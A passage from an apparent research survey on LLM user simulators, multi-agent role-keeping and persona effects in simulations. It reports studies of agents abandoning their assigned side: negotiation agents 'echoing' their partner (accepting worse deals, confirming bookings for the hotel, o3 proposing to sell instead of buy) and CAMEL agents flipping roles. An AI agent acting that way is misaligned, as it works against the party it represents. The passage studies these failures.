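A developer could instead tell the simulator more about the person it is playing. In the tutoring test, adding a student's profile raised Qwen's similarity score from 2.57 to 3.43, far more than steering did. But Jeong and colleagues extracted each profile from the real conversation they then used for comparison, and a developer testing a new product has no such conversation.

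Descriptions written without that help have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a persona for GPT-5 mini. The persona made some of the model's habits more human but evidently made others worse, since its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, automated the search for better descriptions. They started with a program that writes ten different personas for a task, and had a language model revise the program repeatedly. After each revision, they ran the conversations and scored them with a classifier that estimates how likely a conversation is to involve a real person. They also measured how well the ten personas covered the range of behaviour in real conversations, which kept the program from making every customer angry. The resulting personas include a distracted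 commuter and a forgetful elderly person. Their instructions describe how the customer behaves more than who the customer is. For example, a customer might answer only one of the agent's questions at a time or leave the order number out of the first message.

On the retail tasks, the classifier gave the default simulator an average 0.11 probability of being human. Personas from a single request to a model raised this to 0.29, and the evolved program raised it to 0.78. The search had optimised for this classifier, so a blind test with 16 human judges is better evidence. The judges took the evolved simulator for a person 80.4% of the time, the default simulator 46.5%, and actual people 80.0%.

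Chopra and colleagues also trained two copies of a customer-service agent, the first only on conversations with the default simulator and the second on a mixture that included the evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first copy succeeded 29.5% of the time and the second 36.4%. If each copy had about 120 chats, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The second copy also had a lower rate of unwanted actions, 10.2% compared with 18.6%.

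### Models trained on the user's turns

The other approach is to reverse the loss mask and train a model to write the user's side. Naous and colleagues did this with 343,951 real conversations. They gave the model a summary of what each user wanted, without the details, so that it would learn to choose its own words and reveal information gradually. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, stayed in the user's role in 94% of the quiz conversations and scored 63.5 for ending conversations at the right time.

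They also measured how well models predict what real users write, using perplexity, which is $e^{\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the same average loss that training reduces, computed here on the users' tokens. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On conversations from a different collection, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an ordinary assistant of the same size.

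GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant in maths and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues see the lower score as a more realistic estimate. But it doesn't necessarily show that UserLM-8b is a more realistic user, because some of the drop probably has other causes. UserLM-8b revealed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it was much more likely to add its own requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions.

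Zhou and colleagues' comparison supports this caution. On τ-bench, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 for similarity to people, compared with GPT-4o's 71.2, and it sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. UserLM-8b is a small model trained on people's chats with ChatGPT, and Zhou and colleagues think it struggles to follow the detailed instructions in these tasks.

The best evidence that training on users' turns is worthwhile comes from assistants that have practised with the resulting simulators. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes an experiment in which copies of one small assistant practised with different simulators, with everything else held constant. In a study of 283 people writing things like blog posts and personal statements, participants preferred the copy trained with a role-playing simulator to the original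 assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and preferred the copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages to the original 58% of the time.

The role-playing simulator had still produced high scores during training, but the copy trained with it had learned to satisfy one rather predictable simulated user. The automatic judges gave that copy 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the role-playing simulator but 72.9 when it talked to the fine-tuned one. The other copy scored 88.7 and 82.5 with the same two simulators, respectively.

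On a benchmark of real requests, personas closed part of the gap between the plain role-playing simulator and the fine-tuned one. The copy of the assistant trained with the plain simulator beat the original in 55% of comparisons, compared with 61% for the copy trained with personas and 68% for the copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Building the fine-tuned simulator on a larger model raised its figure to 75%, but doing the same for the role-playing simulator gave no clear benefit. The gains were largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, and there was no clear difference in maths or coding. Better simulators seem to train better assistants, at least where success depends on working out what somebody wants.

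### The Assistant among other characters

These results partly fit the persona account. A model can learn to write either side of a conversation, and a direction in its activations separates the two. Naous and colleagues conclude that base models are neutral and can be trained towards either role. They got better results starting from base models than from assistants, and the larger assistant was a worse starting point than the smaller one.

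A base model may be "neutral" without being good at playing a chatbot user. Before training on users' turns, the base models predicted real users' messages less well than the assistant models did, perhaps because they had seen little text in this format. Assistant training also doesn't prevent a model from learning to play the user, since the successful fine-tuned simulators in the experiment with 283 people all started as assistant models.

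The results fit less well with the idea that a system message can simply select a different character. Telling a model that it is a customer changes what it asks for but leaves much of the Assistant's manner in place. In the earlier notation, $p(z \mid c)$ still puts more weight on helpful characters, even when $c$ describes an unhelpful one. Marks and colleagues found a similar effect, in which Claude's preferences affected a coin toss in the user's turn.

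Post-training probably isn't the only cause of simulated users' politeness. The early models of Askell and colleagues, which were given a long prompt instead of post-training, also wrote human turns full of thanks and praise. These models were continuing a prompt that contained many pleasant conversations, so a simulator may be polite partly because the agent it is talking to is polite.

The Assistant is also a single character, trained to have fairly stable traits, while "the user" covers everyone who has typed into a chatbot. Steering a model towards users in general is therefore a different task from describing a particular person, and the steering can interfere with the description.

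The slot a model writes in may also affect how well it plays the user. In the quiz test, GPT-4o received the request for the answer in a user message, and post-training rewards models for helping whoever writes those messages. GPT-4o may have answered because it was still acting as the Assistant, or because it was obeying whoever wrote in the user slot. UserLM-8b writes in the user slot and reads the assistant's words under the assistant's label, so its better performance could come from the labels as well as from its training. Having one model write the same customer's lines from each slot would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the training.

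## Whether agents keep their assigned roles when they talk to each other

A user simulator stands in for a person, but companies also want agents to deal with each other directly. A traveller's agent might negotiate with a hotel's agent, each with its own instructions, with no person present to notice a mistake. This only works if each agent keeps acting for the party it represents.

### One conversation, two histories

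Suppose the negotiation takes four messages. As with a user simulator, each agent has its own history, with the labels swapped:

| Message | Label in the customer's history | Label in the hotel's history |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you have a king room for Thursday?" | assistant | user |
| "I can offer you one for 160 dollars." | user | assistant |
| "I can pay 150 dollars if you add breakfast." | assistant | user |
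| "I can do that. Shall I book it for you?" | user | assistant |

Each agent also has a private system message. The customer's might set a spending limit, and the hotel's might tell it to maximise revenue. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the customer's messages, $h_1$ and $h_2$ the hotel's, and $s_C$ and $s_H$ the two system messages, then

$$c_2 \sim p(c \mid s_C, c_1, h_1), \qquad h_2 \sim p(h \mid s_H, c_1, h_1, c_2).$$

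The text $c_1$ is an assistant turn in the first formula and a user message in the second. Each model therefore receives the format it was trained on, with one assistant (itself) and one user, and the labels don't indicate that the "user" is another assistant.

This makes "I" and "you" harder to follow. In the customer's history, "I can pay 150 dollars" is the customer's own offer, while "I can do that" comes from the hotel. In the hotel's history it is the other way round. Both sentences begin with "I can", so the model has to work out who is speaking from the label or the rest of the sentence.

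Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, recommend storing the conversation once, in a neutral form, and deriving each agent's history from it. The neutral record is a list of pairs $(v_k, m_k)$, where $v_k$ is the speaker of the $k$-th message and $m_k$ is its text. For agent $i$, the application replaces each speaker with

$$\phi_i(v_k) = \begin{cases} \text{self} & \text{if } v_k = i, \\ \text{partner} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

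The text and the order stay the same. In a chat format, "self" corresponds to the assistant slot and "partner" to the user slot, which is where the table's labels come from.

Two slots can't distinguish three or more speakers. If a tour operator joins the negotiation, the hotel's history has one slot for its own words and one for everybody else's. The application can begin some of the hotel's user messages with "Customer:" and others with "Tour operator:", but the role label then shows only that the model didn't write them. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, unquoted instructions from everyone in the user slot would also have equal authority. Luo and Laban's rule extends to groups, with either a separate label for each partner or one shared label, but they tested it only on pairs.

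Some group simulations use more than a plain transcript. In *AgentGroupChat*, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) simulated family members arguing over an inheritance and actors competing for film roles. Each character had its own memory and its own opinions of the others, which it updated from the chat before planning its next moves.

Agents in a group can also take on each other's roles. *ATC* (2026), a paper on keeping agents in role, looks at teams whose members plan, retrieve, check and carry out work in one shared context. A pilot study found a correlation of 0.76 between how far a message departed from the agent's own role and how far it moved into another's, so agents that left their role tended to take on a teammate's. Some of this correlation may come from the measures themselves, since a message that doesn't look like planning is more likely to look like one of the other jobs.

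### Role flipping and endless goodbyes

Researchers ran into these problems soon after they began connecting chat models to each other. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) had two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo work on tasks together. One copy, the "AI user", gave instructions, and the other, the "AI assistant", carried them out. In their main example, a stock trader instructs a Python programmer to build a trading bot. They paired each of 50 user roles with each of 50 assistant roles and wrote ten tasks for each pair, which gave 25,000 conversations.

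Four problems recurred when the agents talked to each other. In role flipping, the agent playing the assistant started giving instructions and the agent playing the user followed them. Sometimes the assistant just repeated the instruction, or promised to do something ("I will...") and never did it. The agents also sometimes thanked each other or said goodbye endlessly. In some of these loops they seemed to recognise that they were stuck but carried on anyway.

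Li and colleagues wrote the system messages to prevent this. In the programmer's message, "you" is the programmer and "I" is the trader, as in the user messages that follow. The message also includes the instructions "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The assistant has to start its replies with "Solution:", and the user has to start its requests with "Instruction:" and produce a special marker when the task is done. The program also stops a conversation if the assistant gives an instruction, or after 40 messages.

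The fixed labels make role flips easy to count. *Under the Surface* (2024) describes a search of CAMEL conversations for "Solution:" in the user's messages and "Instruction:" in the assistant's. This search misses an assistant that gives instructions without using the label. Messages with neither label counted as interruptions, and many were apologies or empty praise.

### Echoing in negotiations

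In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) studied the problem in agents with different goals. An agent echoes when it abandons its assigned identity and speaks or acts like its partner. The agents negotiated hotel bookings, car sales and purchases from suppliers, or played a patient and a doctor. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer, counting each reasoning setting separately, with three sellers: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran over 2,500 conversations across the 66 configurations, using more than 250,000 model calls.

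Each agent had its own tools and a private scoring rule. The hotel customer wanted a king bed and Wi-Fi for at most 150 dollars a night. It gained a point for every dollar below that limit and lost one for every dollar above it. It also gained five points for Wi-Fi and three each for breakfast and late checkout. The hotel gained a tenth of a point for every dollar of profit.

In one conversation, the hotel offered a room with late checkout for 160 dollars. The customer, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, replied that it had saved the offer "for you", listed what the hotel would get, and asked if it could help with anything else. The hotel then confirmed the booking. Under the customer's scoring rule, this deal is worth $-10 + 5 + 3 = -2$ points.

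In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the customer, booked a room under the name John Smith. After the hotel confirmed the reservation, the customer confirmed it back to Mr. Smith and added "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" OpenAI's o3 was supposed to buy lithium cells but wrote a proposal to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

Echoing doesn't always cost the agent money. In one car negotiation, the buyer agent started talking like a dealer and offered to include a backup camera and lower the price. The dealer agent accepted, and the price was 1,000 dollars lower than the dealer's own offer for the car with the camera.

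GPT-4o read each conversation in full, along with a description of both roles, and judged whether either agent had echoed, which one and in which message. People who reviewed 150 conversations agreed with its judgments 91.1% of the time, though they rejected about 13% of the cases it had flagged. The choice of judge affects the totals a good deal. On one sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. The comparisons between the models tested are probably more reliable than the exact rates.

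Echoing rates in the three kinds of negotiation ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. The table shows how much the rates also varied by domain for four of the models.

| Model playing the customer | Lowest rate in a domain | Highest rate in a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 10% |

Capability doesn't explain these differences very well. Two fairly old Llama 3.1 models echoed only 11.5% and 9.1% of the time, less than many stronger models. Reasoning also made little difference. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't. The rates at low, medium and high reasoning effort were 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%. All of these models are more than a year old.

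Customers echoed more than sellers in all three kinds of negotiation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the seller was always one of three strong models, while the customers included much weaker ones. Having the same two models swap sides would be a better test.

Echoing usually started late, at turn 7.6 on average, and became more likely as the conversation went on. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, compared with 8.7 for those without it. The late start may have less to do with length than with the need to confirm the deal, since most negotiations were nearly over by turn seven or eight. Confirming a booking is the hotel's job, and in both hotel examples the customer slipped into the hotel's role when it was time to confirm.

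A company that only counted deals would not notice this, since 93.2% of all conversations ended successfully. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in these conversations, so their rates leave out conversations that failed because an agent had lost its role.

Most models echoed less in the medical consultations, and several didn't echo at all. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient helps the agents keep their roles. But the smaller Llama model echoed in 30% of consultations, far more than it did in negotiations. One patient, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, interpreted its own test results for the doctor and said "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like".

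### Attempts to keep agents in role

Shekkizhar and colleagues wrote three versions of the customer's identity, each stronger than the last. The minimal version only names the role. The behavioural version adds that the agent should act like someone who needs a room and wants good value. The strongest version also says that the agent represents only the customer's interests and isn't responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy.

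Ambiguous wording doesn't seem to be the main cause of echoing. In the minimal version, "You are a customer agent" could easily suggest customer service, and the instructions ask the agent to act on a person's behalf. Stronger wording reduced echoing in some cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% with all three versions.

Changing the format of the replies helped more. The agent had to fill in two fields each time, first a short description of its role and then its message, and the application passed only the message to the other agent. If $r_t$ is the role description and $c$ is the context, the message now comes from

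$$m_t \sim p(m \mid c, r_t).$$

Echoing fell from around 33% to 9% with this method, but that drop overstates the effect. The 9% is an average over 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It leaves out the Gemini models, which couldn't reliably combine this format with tools, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rate of all.

A different kind of reminder, which the application added every few turns to the end of the agent's latest message in the history, failed. The agents started copying it into their replies, where their partners could see it. One customer agent told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, asked if it could help with anything else, and then wrote "You are a customer agent." The two-field format puts the reminder just before the words it is supposed to influence, but here the reminder followed an earlier message, and the agents continued it as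 part of a pattern.

### Why agents echo

A model receives the other agent's messages in the role normally used for a user's requests, so it may treat that agent as someone to serve. Some of the recorded reasoning fits this explanation. After the hotel had confirmed a booking, a customer played by Gemini 2.5 Pro planned a polite closing message and noted that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score anyway!" The message was going to the hotel, so "the user" was apparently the hotel. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that such reasoning often looks like a justification for a decision the model has already made.

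Luo and Laban tested what happens when the labels are wrong. One model played a client with a problem, such as someone overwhelmed by financial planning, and another played the responder, the person the client talks to. In the first condition, the client received an ordinary labelled transcript that wasn't adapted to its point of view. Luo and Laban say such a transcript can put the responder's lines where the client's own earlier words should be. In the second condition, the client received a transcript adapted to its point of view, with "self" and "partner" assigned correctly. The table gives the share of conversations in the first condition that people judged to contain echoing.

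| Client | Responder: GPT-4o mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the client's own view, people found no echoing in any of the nine pairings, though the AI judge still flagged 3% to 24% of these conversations. In one conversation from the first condition, the client asked for help with its finances, then in its next message asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

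This is strong evidence that wrong labels can cause echoing. It also shows that labels can matter a lot, even though Ye and colleagues found that models recognise roles mostly by style. But correct labels don't always prevent echoing. The code that Shekkizhar and colleagues published for their failed reminder correctly puts the agent's own words in assistant turns, and their agents still echoed. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, including the models, the tasks and the length of the messages.

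Correct labels had a smaller effect on how well clients kept their character. Luo and Laban asked each client before the conversation, and again at intervals, about things like what motivated it at this stage of life. They compared the answers with

$$\text{drift}_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0), E(A_t)\big),$$

where $A_0$ is the first answer, $A_t$ is the answer at turn $t$, and $E$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. Correct labels reduced average drift by between 0.006 and 0.042, and for DeepSeek's answers about motivation the difference could easily have been chance. So the labels seem to matter more for keeping the two speakers apart than for stopping a character from gradually changing.

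None of these studies tested whether putting the other agent's messages in the user slot contributes to echoing. A researcher could test this by giving the customer agent the hotel agent's messages as tool results, or as quotations in a transcript, without changing the words. If the customer agent then echoed less, the slot would be part of the cause.

Training may also favour the service side of a conversation, because a hotel clerk is much more like the Assistant than a guest is. This would explain why customers echo more than sellers. If agents simply copied whoever they were talking to, hotels should start asking for discounts about as often as guests start confirming bookings. User simulators also tend to produce polite, forthcoming customers, which fits this explanation. But all the models in these experiments had some training as assistants, and their echoing rates still ranged from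 5% to 70%, so it remains unclear which part of the training matters. Using a model trained on users' turns as the customer could help test the explanation.

On the persona view, a customer agent that seems to copy the hotel agent may instead be reverting to the Assistant, whose manner resembles a hotel clerk's. The customer that asked if it could help with anything else could have been doing either, but the one that repeated the confirmation to Mr. Smith was more clearly copying its partner. Making the hotel agent talk like a pirate would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a customer that copied it would start to talk like a pirate, while one that reverted to the Assistant would stay polite.

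A third explanation is that agents become more alike over a long conversation because the system message loses influence as the partner's messages accumulate. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that training models to give socially desirable answers could make this worse. Shekkizhar and colleagues mention fading attention as a possible cause, but they didn't examine any model's internals. The late start of echoing fits this explanation, but also the one that agents slip when closing the deal. But when GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did echo, they typically started around turn three or four, and the client with the budget advice echoed after only one exchange.

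The agents may also reinforce each other's mistakes. Once one agent has slipped, the slip appears in both agents' histories, and the other agent tends to go along with it. The car dealer answered its customer's sales pitch with "Perfect!", and the responder in the budgeting conversation thanked its client for offering support. A person would probably have objected. Luo and Laban regard this reinforcement as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet corrected the first slip in such a conversation to see whether the agents recover.

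Agents affect each other even when they don't swap roles. For each conversation, Luo and Laban used the client's lines to find the most similar conversation in their data. When GPT-4o mini played both sides, the closest match had the same client persona 96% of the time. This fell to 50% when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the responder and GPT-4o mini still played the client.

### Conversations with no assigned roles

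Feedback between two copies of a model is easier to see when they talk freely, because neither has a customer or a hotel to represent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on tests of that model, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies. The opening prompts were similar to "You have complete freedom".

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then moved to effusive thanks and, by turn 30, usually to spiritual or poetic themes. Some ended in emoji or descriptions of silence. The word "consciousness" averaged about 96 uses per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations settle into from different starting points, and says it didn't train the model to do this.

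An assigned task or role didn't always prevent this state. In automated safety tests where the model had one, about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one interaction, Claude began with a plan for a darknet network and ended with lines in the style of Zen Buddhism.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but stopped before the spiritual stage. Similarly, Li and colleagues gave the agents in CAMEL an end marker because they otherwise kept saying goodbye. Part of this behaviour may therefore come from an application that keeps requesting replies after the conversation is over.

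Later models settle on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarizes a newer test with 200 conversations per model, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%). For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity (46%), roughly the question of whether the copies were only performing, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50%).

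The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports a similar experiment from February 2026 with models from several companies. The system message was "You are a helpful assistant", and each model's end state was roughly the same for all five opening prompts. One pair got stuck on climbing grades and took turns repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale." Under the post, a reader questioned another reported end state, in which a model claims its partner was a person all along. The partner had replied with a new question, so the conversation would have continued if it hadn't reached the 30-turn limit.

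Two copies of a model already write alike, so conversations between them can't show whether different speakers become more similar. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, both with copies of themselves and with each other. Debates between copies ended in a region that depended on the model and not on the topic. Debates between different models usually ended somewhere between the two models' regions, and some models pulled their partners further than others did.

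Different models can also escalate together. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*, another forum post, describes a free conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The models started with the nature of consciousness and moved on to "cosmic comedy" in more and more ornate language.

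## How personas, scenarios and prompt layout steer simulated agents

Researchers who simulate agents usually have them play games, trade or solve cases over many rounds rather than talk freely, and a program writes every prompt. Whoever designs that program decides how to tell the model who it is, what situation it is in and what has happened so far.

### One game in three layouts

Suppose two agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. A system message $s$ tells the first agent that it is a ruthless trader. It is now round three. The first agent cooperated in both earlier rounds, while its partner cooperated in round one and defected in round two.

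The program could run the game as a conversation. The first user message explains the rules and asks for a move, the model replies, and each later user message reports the result and asks again. The third move is then

$$a_3 \sim p(a \mid s, u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, u_3).$$

Or the program could start afresh each round and send one user message with the rules and question $q$ and a table $T_2$ of the two finished rounds:

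$$a_3 \sim p(a \mid s, q, T_2).$$

Or the one user message could be a story $N$ about two grain merchants who ship to each other on credit. In the first month both paid. In the second, one of them kept the money. The third shipment is due, and the model has to decide what the cheated merchant does:

$$a_3 \sim p(a \mid s, N).$$

The events are the same in all three layouts, but the model conditions on different things:

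| | Conversation | Table | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's past moves | Assistant turns, in the model's own words | Entries under "you" | Things a character did |
| The partner's past moves | Reports in user messages | Entries in the same rows | Things another character did |
| Explanations the agent gave with its moves | Still there | Gone, unless the table has a column for them | Only motives that the writer supplies |
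| The agent's hidden reasoning | Depends on the chat template | Gone, unless the program copies it in | None |

The last row matters more now that many models reason before they move. In the conversation layout, Qwen3.8 keeps the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while Gemma 4's rules remove it. In later rounds, Gemma 4 could therefore see that it cooperated in round one but not its reasoning for doing so.

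Earlier findings suggest how the layouts might affect the agent differently. Two cooperative assistant turns probably make a third more likely, since models tend to continue their own pattern. If the model has the blind spot for mistakes in its own turn that Tsui measured, the agent might also stick with a losing policy in a conversation but drop it when the same moves are in a table. The story brings in associations with credit and betrayal, and cheated merchants in fiction often take revenge.

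### A table layout in practice

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, used the table layout to repeat an experiment with 764 people. In each round, an agent picked one of nine places to look for food. Place 1 was worth 1 point, place 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 points for place 9. A predator was more likely to attack at the higher numbers, and an agent lost 10 points if attacked. The agents had to learn how likely attacks were. Each agent played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the partner rounds, each agent chose a place, then both went to the midpoint and got the same result.

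All 800 agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The system message held only a short persona. The user message held the instructions, a table of every round so far and one question. Each row gave the round, the predator, the agent's choice, its prediction of the partner's choice, the partner's actual choice, the midpoint, the result, the points and how the agent had divided the credit or blame. By the last round, the table had 179 rows. The model saw its earlier outputs only as entries in this table. There was no past reasoning to show, because the prompt's optional slots for reasoning had been left empty.

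Each round with a partner took three separate calls, one each for predicting, choosing, and dividing credit or blame. Going by the published templates, the program added a row only after the round ended, so the agent chose its place without seeing the prediction it had just made. A person would remember that prediction, and a conversation layout would include it as the previous assistant turn.

Like the people, the agents moved towards their partners, but in a different way. Other things being equal, a person who was three places ahead of their partner fell back by about 1.1 places in the next round, compared with about 0.2 for an agent. People also responded to their partner's latest change of place, while the agents showed no detectable response to it.

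Okada and colleagues suggest that the personas may have made the agents too predictable to need much adjustment. The layout could also have contributed, because the table lists only the partner's positions. To see how far the partner had moved, the model had to compare two rows, and it had to answer without writing anything down. An agent that could reason before answering, or that got a user message announcing the partner's move, might have responded more. The study used one model and one layout, so it can't separate these explanations.

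The personas also had effects that their wording doesn't suggest. To measure an agent's attitude to risk, the researchers fitted a formula for how much it values place $x$:

$$Q(x) = V(x)\, r(x)^{\theta} - (1 - V(x))\, 10^{\theta}.$$

Here $V(x)$ is the agent's estimate of the chance of escaping attack, $r(x)$ is the reward, and $\theta$ is the agent's attitude to risk. With $\theta = 1$, the 81 points at place 9 weigh about 8 times as much as the loss of 10. They weigh twice as much with $\theta = 0.33$ and about 19 times as much with $\theta = 1.4$.

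The researchers tested eight personas. The two that told the agent to prefer safety made every agent stay at place 1 in every round. The persona they chose as "averse" tells the agent that the best choice has the highest average payoff and that it should weigh gains and losses evenly, leaning towards neither boldness nor caution. Most readers would call that neutral. Agents with this persona had an average $\theta$ of 0.33. The labels therefore describe how Llama behaved when given each persona, and the order might be different with another model.

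### The persona against the story

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) keeps the structure of a game fixed and changes its story. In one version, a student investigates a disease outbreak on an island. In another, a support engineer traces a fault in a company's computers, and in the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each version has four stages, six locations and the same four kinds of action: reading, talking, testing and moving.

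The researchers wrote ten personas of about 80 words each, describing learning styles such as reading carefully or preferring conversation. Each description was the same in every game. They ran 1,890 sessions with LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and a model they list as GPT-4o-OSS-120B, presumably gpt-oss-120b. The table shows how GPT-4o divided its actions, leaving out moves, which made up the rest.

| Action | Disease | Computer fault | Theft |
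|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

The other two models show the same pattern. To compare the influence of story and persona, the researchers used

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the levels of a factor}}{\text{total variation}},$$

so a factor with $\eta^2 = 0.25$ accounts for a quarter of the differences between sessions. For reading, talking and testing, the story's share was 5 to 31 times the persona's. The exception was moving in LLaMA, where the persona accounted for 25% and the story for 21%.

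The names of the actions don't seem to be the reason. When the researchers replaced them with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA", GPT-4o talked even more in the disease game (52% of actions, up from 31%), though this test had only 21 sessions. They also replaced the personas with instructions to use one kind of action at least 60% of the time. The agents mostly shifted towards that kind, but the games still differed about as much as before.

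These effects are large, but "story against persona" is a slightly misleading name for the comparison. The story also changes the agent's job, from student to engineer to detective, and a job is usually considered part of a persona. The experiment therefore compares a job and its setting with a learning style. Under the persona account, we would expect an engineer to read logs whatever their learning style.

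The ratio also depends on which alternatives the researchers chose. The ten personas were mild descriptions of how somebody likes to learn, and most of the variation came from other causes. More extreme personas, such as a recluse who refuses to talk, would have accounted for more of it. Within a single game, though, even the mild personas could make a large difference. In the disease game with LLaMA, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona.

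Wang and colleagues argue that the habits a story prompts often make agents less successful. The evidence is mixed. In the computer game, reading correlated with success for all three models, so reading a lot may have been sensible there. In the disease game, talking correlated negatively with success for GPT-4o (−0.29) but positively for LLaMA (+0.18).

They also tested why some personas keep their effect when the story changes. For each pair of games, they compared how a persona departs from the average agent. The score is 1 if the departures match perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. The persona that "prefers learning through conversation" scored 0.22 with GPT-4o. When they rewrote it without concrete words for actions, so that it valued "collaborative epistemic exchange" instead, the score fell to 0.01.

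The paper describes this as a drop of 95%, which is accurate but makes the result look stronger than it is. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the scores came out above 0.33, so 0.22 could be due to chance. The rewrite is also much harder to understand, which might weaken a persona whether or not it names an action. In a second test, with a persona that wants to examine every source once, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.37. But that persona had scored about zero in the main GPT-4o runs, so the two sets of figures don't seem comparable. Writing personas in terms of concrete actions is probably still good advice, since an agent can follow "talk to people first" in any of the games.

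### The model against the persona

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) tests whether an agent's popularity depends more on its persona or on the model that runs it. The simulated social platform had 20 to 40 agents, each with a persona taken from Moltbook, a real platform for AI agents. The system message gave the agent's name, its biography and up to five of its old posts. On each turn, a user message summarised the agent's recent actions, reminded it of its persona and listed posts it could reply to. This format is closer to the table layout than to a conversation.

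Five open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters ran the agents: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Magistral Small, GLM-4-32B and Gemma 4 31B. The researchers rotated personas among the models, so a persona given to Qwen in one run might go to Magistral in another. This let them separate the persona's effects from the model's. They did 214 runs with two, three or four models on the platform.

They compared the comments each model attracted with what chance would produce. If $X$ and $Y$ are two models, their measure is

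$$H_{X \to Y} = \frac{\text{observed share of comments from } X \text{ to } Y}{\text{share expected if agents commented at random}} - 1.$$

With ten agents for each of two models, about 26% of all comments would go from $X$'s agents to $Y$'s by chance. If 37% do, $H$ is about 0.4. The average $H$ for comments to gpt-oss's agents was 0.39, and every model's agents, including gpt-oss's own, commented on them more than chance would predict. Magistral's agents received fewer comments than chance would predict from every model's agents. In matched runs, the same persona got 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss ran it and 8.9 when Magistral did.

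| Models on the platform | Variation in comments per post explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model matters more as more models join a platform. The choice of models may explain part of this rise. Every run with four models included both gpt-oss, the most popular, and Magistral, the least popular, but only one of the ten possible pairs and three of the ten possible trios include both. A platform with four models from the middle of the ranking might show a much smaller effect.

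The personas influenced what the agents wrote. From a single text, a classifier identified which of 43 personas had written it 33% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance, and identified the model 92% of the time. Knowing the model or the persona hardly helped to predict comments after adjusting for style and length. The prompts never named the model behind a post, so the agents apparently preferred gpt-oss's way of writing.

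The result also depends heavily on the platform's rules. One rule temporarily stopped a model's agents from posting when they had written too large a share of all posts. Without it, GLM-4's agents wrote 74% to 83% of the posts, and the $H$ for gpt-oss fell from +0.27 to −0.52 in the three-model test. Another rule shuffled the order of posts separately for each agent. When every agent saw the same order, Qwen's preference for gpt-oss disappeared. The researchers see the posting rule as a way to separate a post's appeal from the number of posts, which is reasonable, but somebody who built the same platform without it would have reported that gpt-oss repels attention.

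### Personas in a game of trust

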